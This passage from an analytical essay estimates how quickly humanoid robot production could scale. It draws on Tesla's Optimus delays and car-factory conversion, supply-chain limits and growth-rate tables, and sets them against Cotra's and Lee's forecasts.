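American companies have often fallen short of their plans. Tesla planned to make 5,000 Optimus humanoids in 2025 and at least 50,000 in 2026, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*. It built its first production-quality robots only in October 2026 and hadn't disclosed how many, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026). The first ones will collect training data before Tesla gives them productive work in its factories. Between 2022 and September 2026, Tesla delayed Optimus four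 times, according to Live Science.

A shortage of factory space evidently didn't hold back Agility Robotics, another American company. IEEE Spectrum reported that its factory could build more than 10,000 robots a year, but that the company expected to ship only "hundreds" in 2025.

### How quickly production could catch up

If output doubled every year from 50,000 robots in 2026, it would reach 800,000 in 2030 and 12.8 million in 2034, the first year it would exceed the 9.2 million robots a year that the example needs for replacements. That date depends heavily on the rate of growth.

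| Growth in yearly output | First year above 9.2 million |
|---|---|
| Triples each year, as it roughly did in 2026 | 2031 |
| Doubles each year | 2034 |
| Grows 70 percent a year | 2036 |
| Grows 50 percent a year | 2039 |

The 70 percent annual growth rate comes from Smart Analytics Global, which expects output to grow from about 60,000 in 2026 to half a million in 2030. The firm hasn't extrapolated that rate beyond 2030.

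If output doubles every year and the share of failures left unfixed stays at 1 percent, the fleet would reach 12.7 million robots around the start of 2035, about a year before Cotra's date. If the robots lasted ten times as long between failures, the fleet would reach that size around the end of 2033, only a year or so sooner. While output is doubling every year, even a large difference in reliability changes the date very little. Reliability matters much more afterward, when people or machines have to keep producing nine million robots a year.

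Eight doublings aren't guaranteed. Companies will keep buying humanoids only if the robots earn back what they cost, and uses such as theme parks won't create demand for ten million of them. The calculation also assumes that the robots can do the work, which today's can't, and that all of them go to the mines, fabs and power plants that AI depends on.

Car factories could close the gap faster if they switched to making robots, as Shulman suggests. The world makes roughly 90 million vehicles a year, and a humanoid contains far less material than a car. If a tenth of the industry converted, and each factory made only as many robots as it had made cars, those factories would make about 9 million robots a year.

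Tesla is now trying this. The last Model S and Model X cars left the Fremont line in early May 2026. Tesla then stripped out the old equipment in 46 days, according to *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026), and was making robots there by October. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, is aiming for 20,000 a week, or about a million a year. He expects reaching that rate to take "probably at least a year, maybe a little longer," according to Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Stock Reverses After-Hours Gains As Tesla Cuts Full-Year Capex Guidance* (2026). At that rate, one production line would make 20 times as many humanoids a year as the whole world made in 2026, an increase of more than four doublings, but would still supply only about a ninth of the replacements in the example.

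The conversion has also shown that a car factory can't mass-produce humanoids until other companies can make enough gears, motors and sensors. Infobae reports that Tesla calls Optimus the hardest product it has ever had to scale up, because no supply chain exists for humanoid parts. Tesla's engineers have about 10,000 components and production details to sort out, and they still haven't solved the problems with the robot's hands. China also restricts supplies of the rare-earth magnets in the motors. TechNode cautions that car manufacturing methods don't fully carry over to humanoids, which contain many precision parts.

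According to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026), reliability is another major hurdle for Tesla, which wants Optimus to work for long periods without frequent repairs. Musk expects to solve the remaining problems with the robot's design, reliability and service life around the end of 2027, and to start deliveries to customers then. Given the earlier delays, that date may slip. If Tesla reached full production before fixing these problems, it could make a million robots a year that soon needed repairs.

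Lee's estimate of ten to twenty years from a working prototype to mass use looks reasonable given these numbers. He has in mind 100 million to a billion robots, far more than in the example. If annual output started at 50,000 and doubled every year, and no robots wore out, companies would have built 100 million by the end of 2036 and a billion during 2040. That would take roughly ten to fourteen years of uninterrupted growth, though converting car factories might shorten it.

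But Lee doesn't think those years have begun, because nobody has built a prototype with all the abilities of a human body. Cotra could reply that manufacturers of robots that can do only a few simple jobs are already building factories, training suppliers and finding out which parts break. If better software made those robots much more capable, as she expects, a good part of Lee's ten to twenty years would already have passed.
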